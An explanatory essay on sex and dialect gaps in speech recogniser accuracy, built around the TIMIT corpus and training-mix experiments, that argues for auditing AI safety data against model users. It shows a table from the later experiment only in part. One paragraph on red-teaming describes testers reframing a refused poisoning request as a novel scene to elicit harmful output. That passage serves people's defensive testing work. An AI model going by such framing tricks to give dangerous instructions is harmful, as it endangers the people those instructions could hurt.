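# What accuracy gaps by sex and dialect in speech recognition show about auditing AI safety data

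## How speech recognisers are scored and how safety data are made

Automatic speech recognition converts recorded speech into written words. Dictation, captions and voice assistants depend on it. Researchers have measured higher error rates for some groups of speakers, with differences by sex, dialect and other traits. A common explanation is that the recordings used to develop recognisers left those groups out. The usual example is TIMIT, a corpus of 630 American English speakers, 70% of them male, reading ten sentences each. Texas Instruments recorded it in the 1980s for speech research.

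Chatbots and other language models also depend on data that particular people produce, including the data used to teach a model which requests to refuse. The history of speech recognition might be a reason to check whose words and judgements those data contain.

### How a recogniser learns

A recogniser learns from recordings paired with written transcripts. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes one common design, in which the program takes in sound in steps of a hundredth of a second and puts out text one letter at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next letter. Training adjusts the program's internal numbers to make the correct letter more probable. Some recognisers train first on audio without transcripts and need transcribed audio only for the last stage. The amount of audio varies enormously. TIMIT holds about five hours of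 speech, while the second version of Whisper, OpenAI's recogniser, trained on 680,000 hours.

Training fits the system's internal numbers to the voices in the recordings. Jurafsky and Martin therefore treat it as basic knowledge that speech is easier to recognise when the speaker uses the dialect the system was trained on, and that the speech of children and of people with regional or ethnic dialects can be hard to recognise if the system was trained only on adults or on standard speech.

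A fair test of a recogniser uses speakers it wasn't trained on, since it could do well on a familiar speaker by having fitted that person's habits. Garofolo, Lamel and colleagues (1993), in the corpus manual *DARPA TIMIT Acoustic-Phonetic Continuous Speech Corpus CD-ROM*, put 462 speakers in a training set and the other 168 in a test set. They also kept two sentences out of the test because all 630 people had read them, so a recogniser would already have been trained on those words.

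### Word error rate and phone error rate

The standard score is the word error rate. A scoring program lines up the recogniser's output with a transcript of what the speaker really said, finds the smallest number of changes that turns one into the other, and divides by the length of the transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Here $S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of deleted (missing) words, $I$ the number of inserted (extra) words and $N$ the number of words actually spoken. One of the two sentences that every TIMIT speaker read is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." Suppose a recogniser produces this:

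| Spoken | she | had | your | dark | suit | in | greasy | wash | water | all | – | year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | she | had | – | dark | soot | in | greasy | wash | water | all | the | year |

The recogniser dropped "your", turned "suit" into "soot" and added "the". Three errors in eleven spoken words give a word error rate of about 27 percent.

Word error rate can exceed 100 percent, because extra words add to the numerator but not the denominator. A stray "the" and a lost "suit" each count as one error, although losing "suit" does more damage to the meaning. Scorers usually standardise both texts before comparing them, for example by removing "um" and treating "I'm" and "I am" as the same. People do not achieve a rate of zero either. *ASR Metrics*, from NIST, the American standards agency that ran many of the field's evaluations, reports a word error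 rate of 10.3 percent for human-made closed captions in one of the agency's collections.

Phone error rate is the same fraction counted over individual speech sounds, which phoneticians call phones. The TIMIT manual prints the sound labels for one woman's reading of the sentence above, and there are 39 of them without the silence at either end. In the invented output, the missing "your" removes two sounds, "soot" has one wrong vowel, and "the" adds two sounds. Five errors over 39 labels is about 13 percent, roughly half the word error rate for the same mistakes. In practice, researchers merge TIMIT's very fine labels into a smaller set before scoring, a step that *FA-Bench* (2026) calls the conventional reduction. *BabAR* (2026), a study of young children's speech, reports phone error rates below 10 percent for current systems on adults reading aloud in clean conditions, but above 120 percent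 for two of the systems it tested on small children.

Counting errors in sounds can reveal dialect differences that counting errors in words cannot. The woman in the manual's example is from the Southern dialect region, and her labels show "greasy" with a *z*. Other Americans say it with an *s*, and the sentence's designers chose the word to bring out that difference. A recogniser that wrote down an *s* for her would get the sound wrong but could still get the word right.

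*Evaluating Bias in Phoneme-Based Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) tested whether phone error rate merely penalises accents, using a version of the measure that penalises confusions between similar sounds less. Error rates fell and the gaps between groups narrowed, but the pattern across groups stayed the same, so such confusions explain only part of the gaps.

### Accuracy gaps and pooled scores

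An accuracy gap is the difference in error rate between two groups of speakers on comparable speech. Jurafsky and Martin list error rates of roughly 1.4 percent for a standard set of clear audiobook recordings and 16.2 percent for a set of interviews in African American English, a rule-governed variety that many, but not all, African Americans speak. The difference between these rates is not an accuracy gap, because interviews are harder to transcribe than audiobooks whoever is speaking. In the same list, telephone calls between family members have an error rate of roughly 11 percent.

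Even on comparable speech, the size of a gap depends on how one expresses it. Patel, Hutiri and colleagues (2025), in *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested Dutch recognisers on several groups. On read speech, one system had a word error rate of 21.5 percent for native teenagers and 57.2 percent for non-native adults, a gap of 35.7 percentage points. When the same groups talked to a machine instead of reading, the rates were 38.6 and 59.4 percent, a gap of 20.8 points. Both error rates rose, but the gap shrank because the teenagers' rate rose more. A gap therefore means little without the two error rates. Patel and colleagues recommend a relative measure, which divides the difference by the error rate of the best-served group. By that measure, the gap is 166 percent on read speech and 54 percent on speech to a machine.

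Most published results have been a single number for everybody. Such a pooled score is a weighted average:

$$E_{\text{pool}} = \sum_g w_g E_g, \qquad w_g = \frac{N_g}{N}$$

$E_g$ is the error rate of group $g$, $N_g$ is the number of words that group spoke in the test, and $N$ is the total number of words in the test. Each group's weight, $N_g/N$, depends on who is in the test set. TIMIT's full test set has 112 men and 56 women reading eight scored sentences each, so the weight is about two thirds for men and one third for women.

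A recogniser with error rates of 20 percent for men and 26 percent for women would have the same pooled error rate, 22 percent, as one with 18 percent for men and 30 percent for women, but the second recogniser's gap is twice as wide. A small group can have very little effect on the pooled score. Only 11 of the 168 test speakers come from New England, so if their error rate doubled from 20 to 40 percent, the pooled score would rise by about 1.3 points.

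A pooled score can also improve while one group's results get worse. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) measured how speech models perform after engineers remove parts of them to make them cheaper to run. In one model, a light cut lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6 to 21.1 percent but raised the rate for Black speakers, which was already the highest of any group.

One remedy is to give every group equal weight. *Summary of the ChinaVoices Challenge 2026* (Liao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that scored recognisers this way on 16 Chinese dialects. Equal weighting stops large groups from dominating the score, but the average can still hide differences between groups. The winning system had an average error rate of 11.08 percent, counted over written characters, as is usual for Chinese, but its rates ranged from 5.11 percent on the Shaanxi dialect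 to 26.98 percent on Hakka. The simplest remedy is to report each group's error rate separately, which is the most common practice in research on fairness in speech technology, according to the survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026).

### Representative data and balanced data

To say that a group is missing from a dataset, one needs something to compare the dataset with. The representation ratio is a group's share of the data divided by its share of the population the system serves:

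$$R_g = \frac{\text{share of the dataset}}{\text{share of the population served}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the group's share of the speakers equals its share of the population. Women are 30 percent of TIMIT's speakers and about 51 percent of the American population, so their ratio is 0.30 / 0.51, or about 0.59. For men the ratio is 0.70 / 0.49, or about 1.43. The choice of denominator depends on who the users are. TIMIT was a research corpus with no customers, so the national population stands in for its users. A product sold in forty countries, or mostly to teenagers, would need a different denominator.

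Data are representative when every group's ratio is 1, and balanced when every group appears in equal amounts, whatever its share of the population. The two standards give similar numbers for sex. TIMIT has 192 women among its 630 speakers, and would have about 321 if it were representative or 315 if it were balanced. The standards differ much more for small groups. A dialect spoken by 2 percent of the population would get about 13 of 630 places in a representative corpus, and about 79 in one balanced across eight dialects.

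If a proportional sample includes only thirteen speakers from a group, that may be too few to train on or to measure an error rate with. A balanced set solves this problem, but its pooled score no longer describes the average user. The ChinaVoices organisers chose balance, with roughly 20 hours for each dialect. Texas Instruments also aimed for equal numbers from its eight regions but fell short.

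### How safety data come about

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast quantity of text. This training does not stop it from explaining how to poison someone, so developers add safety training, which teaches the model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive ones. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the two main methods in an earlier draft chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*.

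The first is training on examples. Each example pairs a prompt (the text a user types) with a good answer, and the model learns to produce similar answers. Sometimes people write both halves, as they did for Aya, a multilingual collection. Some 3,000 volunteers, who between them were fluent in 65 languages, wrote 204,000 pairs for it. Increasingly, language models do much of the writing. In one safety project that Jurafsky and Martin describe, researchers picked harmful questions from existing collections, such as how to embezzle money. A language model reworded the questions and drafted safe replies, which the researchers read before using them. As few as 500 such examples, mixed into a much larger training set, made models substantially less harmful, so a small number of authors can have a large effect.

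The second method uses comparisons, and it goes in steps:

1. The developer collects prompts. In work leading up to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained this way, they came from customers' requests.
2. The model produces several answers to each prompt.
3. A rater, meaning a person paid or recruited to judge model outputs, puts the answers in order. Ranking four answers yields six pairs, each with a winner and a loser.
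4. A second model, the reward model, learns from those pairs to give any answer a score.
5. The language model trains to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

Step 4 rests on a simple formula. If two answers have scores $z_i$ and $z_j$, the probability that a rater prefers the first is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_i - z_j)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible, on average over all the pairs. This average resembles a pooled score, because a group of raters who supply 2 percent of the pairs carries 2 percent of the weight, and the basic formula does not include the rater's identity. Some methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly from the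 pairs, but they also average over the pairs. Developers also take preferences from users' votes on websites such as Reddit, or have another language model do the ranking.

Red-teaming supplies a different kind of data. Employees, outside experts or paid crowd workers write prompts meant to make a model behave harmfully, so that developers can find and fix the failures. If the model refuses to explain how to poison food, a tester might ask for the explanation as a scene from a novel. Someone then judges whether the answer counts as harmful. Developers can pair some of the successful attacks with safe answers to make new training examples, and set others aside to test later versions of the model. They now also use other language models to generate attacks, though people still decide what the attacks should look for.

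People shape safety data as writers of prompts and answers, as raters and as testers. For each role, a group's representation ratio is its share of the people in that role divided by its share of the model's users.

### The argument from speech to safety

Written out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs:

1. TIMIT recorded some groups of speakers too little.
2. Recognisers trained on such data make more errors on those groups, and the shortage of recordings is the reason.
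3. Pooled scores hid the difference.
4. Safety data are skewed in a similar way: the people who write, rate and attack differ from the people who use the models.
5. A similar failure follows, so that models are less safe or less useful for the groups that had little part in the data.
6. Developers should therefore audit safety data against the population of users.

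## Who was recorded for TIMIT

The argument starts from the claim that TIMIT underrepresents some groups of speakers. This is easy to check for sex and region, because the corpus manual by Garofolo and colleagues lists the number of speakers in each group. Here are the counts for the whole corpus and the full test set.

| Region | Men | Women | Total | Women's share | Men in test set | Women in test set |
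|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New England | 31 | 18 | 49 | 37% | 7 | 4 |
| Northern | 71 | 31 | 102 | 30% | 18 | 8 |
| North Midland | 79 | 23 | 102 | 23% | 23 | 3 |
| South Midland | 69 | 31 | 100 | 31% | 16 | 16 |
| Southern | 62 | 36 | 98 | 37% | 17 | 11 |
| New York City | 30 | 16 | 46 | 35% | 8 | 3 |
| Western | 74 | 26 | 100 | 26% | 15 | 8 |
| Moved around | 22 | 11 | 33 | 33% | 8 | 3 |
| All | 438 | 192 | 630 | 30% | 112 | 56 |

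Two of the percentages in the manual are wrong. It lists women as 27 percent of New England's speakers, but 18 out of 49 is 37 percent. It lists men as 67 percent of North Midland's, but 79 out of 102 is 77 percent. In both rows the printed shares for men and women add up to only 90 percent, so each error is probably a one-digit slip. The errors affect North Midland, which has the lowest share of women, and New England, which ties with the South for the highest.

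Men outnumber women in every region, by less than two to one in New England and by more than three to one in North Midland.

### How Texas Instruments found its speakers

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded TIMIT. Researchers at MIT, Texas Instruments and the research institute SRI International each supplied some of the sentences, and Texas Instruments made the recordings. In a 1986 paper that Garofolo and colleagues reprinted in the manual, Lamel, Kassel and Seneff of MIT wrote that a complete speech database should ideally have at least several hundred speakers of varying ages, both male and female, with good coverage of the major regional dialects. They set no proportion of men to women and did not mention race.

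Most of the speakers were the company's staff. Many had recently joined the firm and moved to the Dallas area, which helps explain how a company in Texas could find 49 New Englanders. The company assigned speakers to regions by where they had lived between the ages of 2 and 10, regardless of how they sounded. Someone who grew up in Boston and then spent twenty years in Dallas would still count as a New Englander, even if the accent had faded.

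Texas Instruments tried to recruit equal numbers from all eight regions, about 79 people each, but gave up because limited time and a single recording site made this impractical. The schedule was tight. In another of the reprinted papers, from 1986, William Fisher and colleagues at Texas Instruments reported that they had promised to send out recordings of 20 speakers a week from January and expected to finish in April. New England, New York City and the "moved around" group ended up well below the target.

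There is no sign of a similar attempt to recruit equal numbers of men and women. Byrd (1992), in *Preliminary results on speaker-dependent variation in the TIMIT database*, noted that the designers explained neither their choice of regions nor the marked shortage of women. The manual, published the following year, gave a source for the regions but no reason for the shortage. The obvious guess is that most of the speakers were men because most of the company's staff were. This fits the method of recruitment, but the manual has no staff figures to test it against.

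TIMIT excluded some groups by design. Every speaker on the disc is a native speaker of American English, and a speech pathologist checked that none had a clinical speech disorder. The company also recorded a few people with foreign accents or with severe speech or hearing abnormalities as "auxiliary" subjects, but left them off the disc. The representation ratio for immigrants who learned English later in life is therefore zero.

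The speakers were also unusually well educated. In an early release with 420 of them, Byrd found that 79 percent of the women and 88 percent of the men had college degrees, about 85 percent overall. In the 1990 census, about 20 percent of American adults aged 25 and over had a bachelor's degree, so graduates were about four times as common in TIMIT as in the population.

The representation ratio for people without a degree was about 0.15 / 0.80, or 0.19. Women's ratio was 0.59, so by this measure people without degrees were considerably more underrepresented than women.

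To their credit, TIMIT's makers included a file on the disc that lists each speaker's sex, region, birth date, height, race and education. Anyone with the disc can therefore break down a recogniser's results by any of these traits, as long as the test set contains enough speakers of each kind.

### Whether the eight regions are real dialects

TIMIT sorts its speakers into eight regions, but Garofolo and colleagues did not claim that each was a distinct dialect. They took six of the regions from a 1982 teaching text by the linguistics department of Ohio State University. The exceptions were the West, where nobody knew the dialect boundaries with any confidence, and a group the manual labels "Army Brat", for people who moved around a lot as children. These two groups hold 133 of the 630 speakers, about a fifth of the corpus. In their 1986 paper, Fisher and colleagues called the divisions "assumed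 dialectal areas".

In *Studies for an Adaptive Recognition Lexicon*, also reprinted in the manual, Michael Cohen and colleagues at SRI studied the two sentences that all 630 people read. They picked 18 points where pronunciation can vary, such as the *t* in "water", and noted what each speaker did. Region, though a rough label, predicted some of these choices. New Englanders, for example, tended to drop the *r* in "your". But age, race, sex, education and speaking speed also predicted pronunciation, and SRI had written the sentences to bring out regional differences, which made those differences easier to find.

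The same team used a computer to sort the speakers into ten groups by pronunciation alone. They then had four new people read the two sentences 24 times each, over three sessions. Most of each person's readings fell into two or three of the ten groups. Eleven of the twelve readings that the team asked for at a slow, careful pace fell into the same group, whoever was speaking. So a person's pronunciation shifts with reading pace, and a fixed label such as "Northern" can describe only part of it.

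Byrd found similarly mixed results across more of the sentences. Region strongly affected how often speakers used a glottal stop, the catch in the throat in the middle of "uh-oh". New Englanders and New Yorkers used it more than their share of the speakers would predict. Region had a weaker effect on speaking speed and no detectable effect on how often people turned the *t* in "suit in" or "water" into a quick *d*-like sound.

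Speech differed more clearly by sex. Women took an average of 2.85 seconds to read each of the two shared sentences, and men took 2.68. When a sentence ended in a consonant such as *p*, *t* or *k*, women released it with an audible puff of air 67 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for men. Women also used more glottal stops, while men more often weakened their vowels to a neutral "uh" sound.

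These habits complicate the second premise of the argument, that recognisers make more errors on groups with fewer recordings. A recogniser trained mostly on men has had less chance to learn how women speak, which evidently differs from how men speak. But women's slower speech and fully pronounced final consonants might make them easier to recognise. We can't tell which effect is larger from the head count alone, only from experiments that change the mix of training speech.

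Another way to test the regional labels is to see whether listeners can identify a speaker's region. Clopper and Pisoni (2001) played TIMIT recordings to 18 undergraduates at Indiana University and asked them to choose each speaker's region on a map. The 66 speakers were all white men in their twenties, eleven from each of six regions, so listeners could not rely on differences in sex, race or age. The test excluded the New York City and "moved around" groups.

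The students chose the right region about 30 percent of the time, compared with the 17 percent expected from guessing. When Clopper and Pisoni merged the six regions into three, accuracy rose to 60 percent. They paired New England with the North, the South with the South Midland, and the West with the North Midland.

Some of that rise is automatic, because merging regions turns some wrong answers into right ones. Each region has one partner among the five wrong choices. If the students had scattered their wrong answers evenly, a fifth of them would have become correct after the merger:

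$$0.30 + \frac{0.70}{5} = 0.44$$

The actual figure was well above 44 percent, so the students were confusing neighbouring dialects but had some grasp of the three broad groups. Clopper and Pisoni also measured the recordings and confirmed that the dialects differed acoustically. Some differences matched stereotypes, such as "dak" for "dark" in New England and "greazy" for "greasy" in the South. The results suggest that TIMIT's regions are finer than an ordinary listener can reliably tell apart, though eighteen students from one university can't settle how many dialects the United States has.

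### Which regions Indian listeners found hardest

The labels also predict how well people understand the speakers. Singh, Rao MV and colleagues (2021), in *A Study on Native American English Speech Recognition by Indian Listeners*, had 500 Indian students type out what they heard in TIMIT recordings. Each student transcribed ten of the 500 sentences used, which gave ten transcriptions per sentence. The team then scored the students by word error rate, as is done for speech recognition systems.

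| Speaker's region | Sentences | Listeners' word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Moved around | 15 | 15.7% |
| Northern | 156 | 17.5% |
| New York City | 21 | 19.9% |
| North Midland | 55 | 20.3% |
| Western | 32 | 20.7% |
| New England | 117 | 23.0% |
| Southern | 43 | 28.5% |
| South Midland | 61 | 29.9% |

The two southern regions have the worst results. The Indiana students tended to confuse these same two regions, and the students in India rated speakers from them as the hardest to follow.

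The Northern speakers may have seemed clearer simply because their sentences were easier, rather than because of their accent. Singh and colleagues had sorted the sentences into easy, medium and hard by how common their words were, and listeners' error rates were 17.4, 23.2 and 30.8 percent respectively. About 61 percent of the Northern speakers' sentences were easy, compared with only 28 percent of the South Midland speakers'.

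If every region's listeners had made the average number of errors for each level of difficulty, the error rate would have been about 20.9 percent for the Northern sentences and about 23.9 percent for the South Midland sentences. By this rough estimate from the published numbers, sentence difficulty accounts for about 3 points of the 12.4-point gap. Dialect is a reasonable explanation for the rest, although the individual speakers and their sex could also have contributed.

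The results for the smaller groups are less reliable because the "moved around" figure comes from only 15 sentences and the New York figure from 21. Singh and colleagues wrote that their sentences were spread over the regions in proportion to TIMIT, but by their own counts 117 of the 500 sentences, or 23 percent, came from New England, which supplied 8 percent of TIMIT's speakers. This distorts the overall average but doesn't bias the error rate for any one region.

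These error rates also depend on the listeners, who were Indian students aged 19 to 23. Listeners from Tennessee would presumably have found other accents hard. A speech recognition system's error rates likewise depend on both the speaker and the system, with training data taking the place of a listener's upbringing.

### What the speakers were given to read

TIMIT's speakers sat in a booth and read sentences from a screen instead of choosing their own words. Speakers who made a mistake read the sentence again, but Garofolo and colleagues note that a variant pronunciation did not count as a mistake. People could therefore keep their accents, but the grammar came from whoever had written the sentences.

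SRI wrote the two sentences that every speaker read, and MIT wrote another 450 by hand. Texas Instruments chose the other 1,890 with a computer program that looked for varied combinations of sounds. It searched about 10,000 sentences from the Brown Corpus, a collection of printed American English, and 136 lines of dialogue from stage plays. Two linguists and a speech pathologist then checked that the selected sentences were acceptable English. Some sponsors had worried that these sentences were too "written". Fisher and colleagues replied that natural speech was "replete with run-on sentences, self-corrections, and ungrammaticality".

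Martin (2021), in *Spoken Corpora Data, Automatic Speech Recognition, and Bias Against African American Language*, studied one feature that such a process leaves out, which linguists call the habitual "be". In African American English, "I be in my office by 7:30" means that the speaker is usually in the office by then. The habitual "be" follows regular rules, and standard English needs an extra word such as "usually" to express its meaning. Martin searched for it in the transcripts of TIMIT and three other corpora that developers use to train and test recognisers (Switchboard, Fisher and LibriSpeech). Martin compared these with the Corpus of Regional African American Language, a collection of recorded speech. The habitual "be" was far rarer in the four recogniser corpora, and it appeared in far fewer of their transcripts and next to a narrower range of words.

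Martin concludes that the four corpora are biased against African American English and probably contribute to higher error rates for Black users. Martin's counts of words in the transcripts directly support the claim of bias, but the link to error rates is an inference, since Martin did not train or test a recogniser.

TIMIT's speakers all read from the same stock of sentences, so the habitual "be" would have been just as rare if all 630 had been African American. Recruiting more Black speakers would have added their pronunciation to the corpus but not their grammar. A representation ratio that counts people could have reached 1 without showing this gap.

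### What the test sets can detect

Developers of a speech recogniser can only notice an accuracy gap between groups if the test includes enough speakers from each group. TIMIT comes with two test sets. Garofolo and colleagues wanted the test to include at least one man and one woman from every dialect region.

The smaller "core" set, the recommended minimum, has 24 speakers, with two men and one woman from each region. With only one woman per region, it can't separate the effect of dialect on women's error rates from differences between individual women. If a system has a high error rate on the woman from New York, the cause could be her accent, a quiet voice or the eight sentences she read.

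The full test set has 168 speakers, and its make-up is partly accidental. Seven people read each of MIT's sentences. Once the 24 core speakers were in the test, everyone else who had read the same MIT sentences had to join them, so that the recogniser would not train on sentences used in the test. This added 144 people regardless of region, so the full set includes 16 of the 31 South Midland women but only 3 of the 23 from North Midland.

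How much three speakers can tell us depends on how much people vary. The usual measure of the uncertainty in an average is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of speakers in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation of their error rates, which measures how far individuals typically are from the group's average. The results below assume that $s$ is 5 percentage points, and they would all double if it were 10. For the three North Midland women, the standard error is 5 / √3, or 2.9 points. It is 0.7 points for all 56 women and 0.5 points for the 112 men.

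An accuracy gap compares two averages, so it has the uncertainty of both:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{gap}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

As a rule of thumb, a gap must be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation. The table applies this rule to several comparisons.

| Comparison | Speakers | Standard error of the gap | Smallest gap that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
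| Women and men, full set | 56 and 112 | 0.8 points | about 1.6 points |
| Women and men, core set | 8 and 16 | 2.2 points | about 4.3 points |
| Women and men from North Midland, full set | 3 and 23 | 3.1 points | about 6.1 points |
| New England and Northern, full set | 11 and 26 | 1.8 points | about 3.6 points |
| Both southern regions and everyone else, full set | 60 and 108 | 0.8 points | about 1.6 points |

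If a recogniser had a true error rate of 20 percent for men and 23 percent for women, the full test set would probably reveal the gap, but only to someone who scored the sexes separately. On the core set, the same gap could easily be mistaken for chance. If the extra errors were confined to women from one region, even the full set would be of little use for detecting them.

TIMIT therefore works reasonably well for detecting a difference between men and women, but poorly for detecting one between dialects unless regions are merged into larger groups. Its skew towards men does little harm here, since the standard error of the gap would also round to 0.8 points with 84 women and 84 men. Publishing only the pooled score would hide a sex gap, but the shortage of women in the test set would not.

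No scoring method can show how well a recogniser works for groups that were not recorded. TIMIT includes no speakers with foreign accents, so a recogniser could get every word they said wrong without changing its TIMIT score.

### Testing on the wrong speakers

In *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, Markl and McNulty (2022) discuss TIMIT together with Switchboard and CallHome, two collections of American telephone conversations from around the same period. Researchers kept using all three as benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing systems. Markl and McNulty call TIMIT's speakers a convenience sample, meaning the people who were easiest to reach. None of the three corpora is balanced by gender, and most of their speakers appear to be white, although only TIMIT's documentation records race.

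Markl and McNulty argue that if hardly anyone in a test speaks a certain way, a recogniser that fails on such speech scores almost as well as a rival that handles it. The failure goes unnoticed, and the recogniser's makers have little incentive to fix it. Choosing a benchmark therefore means deciding, intentionally or not, whose speech a recogniser has to get right. Researchers have since found that commercial recognisers make more errors for Black speakers. Markl and McNulty also point out that a single error rate for everyone could have hidden this, because the researchers might have blamed the high figure on the difficulty of transcribing conversation.

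This argument rests on reasoning about how benchmarks work. Markl and McNulty don't measure how much any company's choices depended on a TIMIT score, and companies also test on their own recordings, which outsiders rarely see. The arithmetic is still sound, because a group with no weight in a test can't affect its result.

Markl and McNulty are fair to the people who made the corpora. TIMIT served a fairly narrow purpose, research on speech technology, mostly in universities, and its designers probably did not expect anyone to test new recognisers on it thirty years later. Its designers plainly cared about regional variety, if not ethnic variety. Markl and McNulty also think the imbalance may matter less in TIMIT than in the telephone corpora, where men and women could differ in speaking style as well as voice. They accept that a benchmark need not represent every user if researchers only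 want to compare a new system with an older one. They criticise people who, in the 2020s, still took a good score on such a test as a sign that a recogniser would work for the public.

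## Experiments that change the sex or dialect mix of training speech

TIMIT had few female speakers, but counting speakers can't show whether the shortage causes recognition errors. Many researchers assume it does. *No Pitch Left Behind* (2023) calls the under-representation of female voices the key factor behind women's higher error rates, and proposes altering the pitch of training recordings to make up for it.

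Testing that claim requires training the same recogniser several times and changing only who speaks in the training recordings. Researchers have done this by varying the mix of men and women in English and French, and the mix of dialects in Irish.

### Training on one sex at a time

The bluntest version of the experiment leaves one sex out completely. Madhavaraj, Ananthapadmanabha and Ramakrishnan (2018), in *Subjective and objective experiments on the influence of speaker's gender*, trained one set of recognisers on the 3,260 recordings of men in TIMIT's training set and another on the 1,360 recordings of women. They then tested both sets on both sexes. Each set had four models of increasing sophistication. These are the phone error rates for the simplest and the best:

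| Model | Training speech | Errors on men | Errors on women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | Men only | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| Simplest | Women only | 39.2% | 26.0% |
| Best | Men only | 16.8% | 25.1% |
| Best | Women only | 26.1% | 18.6% |

Men and women were affected about equally when their sex was left out of the training speech. With the simplest model, women's error rate rose from 26.0 to 39.2 percent when the recogniser was trained only on men, and men's rate rose by almost the same amount when it was trained only on women. Women's speech was also not much harder to recognise in itself. The recogniser trained on women had fewer than half as many recordings as the one trained on men, yet its error rate on women was within a percentage point of the other's error rate on men.

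The gaps are smaller for the best model mainly because it adapts to each speaker. Men usually have longer vocal tracts than women, which gives their vowels lower resonances. A recogniser without adaptation compares every voice with the same stored patterns. One with adaptation first uses a person's own recordings to work out a correction:

$$\hat{x} = A_s x + b_s$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers describing a very short stretch of sound, and $\hat{x}$ is the corrected list. The program chooses $A_s$ and $b_s$ for speaker $s$ so that the corrected speech fits its stored patterns as well as possible. If those patterns came from men's speech, the correction moves a woman's vowels closer to men's.

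The third of the four models lacked this adaptation but was otherwise almost the same as the best one. When trained on men, it had an error rate of 18.2 percent on men and 39.2 percent on women, a gap of 21.0 points. Adaptation cut the gap to 8.3 points. As a share of the men's error rate, the measure Patel and colleagues recommend, the gap fell from 115 to 49 percent. Some gap remained, perhaps because one correction per speaker can't supply speech habits missing from the training data, such as the puff of air that women in TIMIT more often added to a final *t*.

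To find which sounds cause the mismatch between the sexes, Madhavaraj and colleagues also spliced pieces of women's recordings into men's recordings of the same sentence. They first swapped the silences and all the unvoiced sounds, such as *s* and *t*, which people make without vibrating the vocal cords. These take up nearly half of a typical recording, but the swap raised the best male-trained recogniser's error rate on men only from 16.8 to 18.6 percent. Fifty human listeners almost never noticed it. When the team also swapped two neighbouring voiced sounds, such as vowels, the error rate reached 23.2 percent. Most of the mismatch therefore seems to lie in voiced sounds. The splicing itself may have added some errors, since putting men's *t*s and *p*s into women's sentences made the male-trained recogniser slightly worse on them, even though more male speech should have helped.

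Women's representation ratio was zero in this experiment, compared with 0.59 in TIMIT. The 8.3-point gap therefore shows the effect of training a recogniser of this kind without any women's speech. TIMIT's 70/30 mix of men and women would presumably do less harm, but Madhavaraj and colleagues didn't train a recogniser on the full mix, so they can't say how much less.

Even total absence would be easy to miss in a pooled score. TIMIT's full test set is two thirds male, so the best male-trained recogniser would score

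$$E_{\text{pool}} = \tfrac{2}{3} \times 16.8 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 25.1 = 19.6$$

The 8.3-point gap raises the pooled error rate only 2.8 points above the men's rate. A recogniser that kept the men's rate at 16.8 percent and matched the female-trained model's 18.6 percent on women would have a pooled error rate of 17.4 percent. Someone who saw only the published rates of 19.6 and 17.4 percent could easily attribute the difference to better engineering.

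### Blaming the 70/30 split

Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?*, used a recogniser trained on TIMIT's men and women together. They reported better results for men and attributed them to the 70/30 split between men and women. These results measure the quality of explanations of the recogniser's output, not its accuracy.

The method silences random pieces of a recording, checks whether a particular sound disappears from the recogniser's output, and ranks the pieces by how much they matter to that sound. A good explanation of the *d* in "dark" should rank first the piece of audio that TIMIT's linguists marked as the *d*. The simplest method ranked the correct piece first for 42 percent of men's sounds and 35 percent of women's. The best method did so for 86 percent of men's and 84 percent of women's. Both methods were tested on the same recogniser, so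 the male advantage fell from seven points to two without any change to the training speech.

Wu and colleagues also counted the recogniser's most common mistakes on "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year". One was transcribing "er" as the vowel of "suit". Its frequency was 0.54 for men and 0.28 for women, the reverse of what the 70/30 explanation predicts. One kind of mistake doesn't show which sex the recogniser transcribed more accurately overall, and Wu and colleagues didn't publish an error rate for each sex. They also tested on all 630 speakers, most of whom are in TIMIT's usual training set, so the recogniser had probably been trained on many of the same voices.

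### Varying the share of women

In French broadcasting, a shortage of women's speech in the training data coincided with lower accuracy for women. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) examines a recogniser trained on about 100 hours of radio and television. Women made up 33 percent of the speakers but only 23 percent of the speaking time, so counting speakers would overstate the amount of female speech in the training data. On 70 hours of other broadcasts, the average word error rate was 42.9 percent for women and 34.3 percent for men.

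The gap varied widely with the speaker's role and the type of speech, though. Among presenters and others who spoke often, the median error rate was 21 percent for both sexes. On prepared speech, such as news reports, the median was slightly lower for women (18 percent) than for men (21 percent). On spontaneous speech, mostly debates and entertainment, the average was 61.3 percent for women and 46.5 percent for men. The training mix was the same in every case, so it can't fully explain why the gap appeared in debates but not in news reports.

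Garnerin and colleagues suggest that speaker adaptation explains part of the pattern. The recogniser can adapt better to a presenter, who speaks a lot, than to a guest who says two sentences, and female guests start further from the mostly male speech it was trained on. This is plausible, but the team didn't run the obvious check of switching adaptation off. They also used only one training mix, so they couldn't say what a balanced one would have done.

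The same three researchers, Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, changed the mix in a later study, *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data* (2021). They built five training sets from LibriSpeech, a large collection of audiobook readings. Three sets had 3,816 books each, with women reading 30, 50 or 70 percent of them. The other two had 2,671 books each, with readers of only one sex. The test had 87 books read by 40 other people. In the table, the *p*-value is the probability of seeing a difference this large by chance if the recogniser treated men and women alike.

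| Training books read by women | Errors on women | Errors on men | Gap | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (smaller set) | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 points | below 0.000001 |
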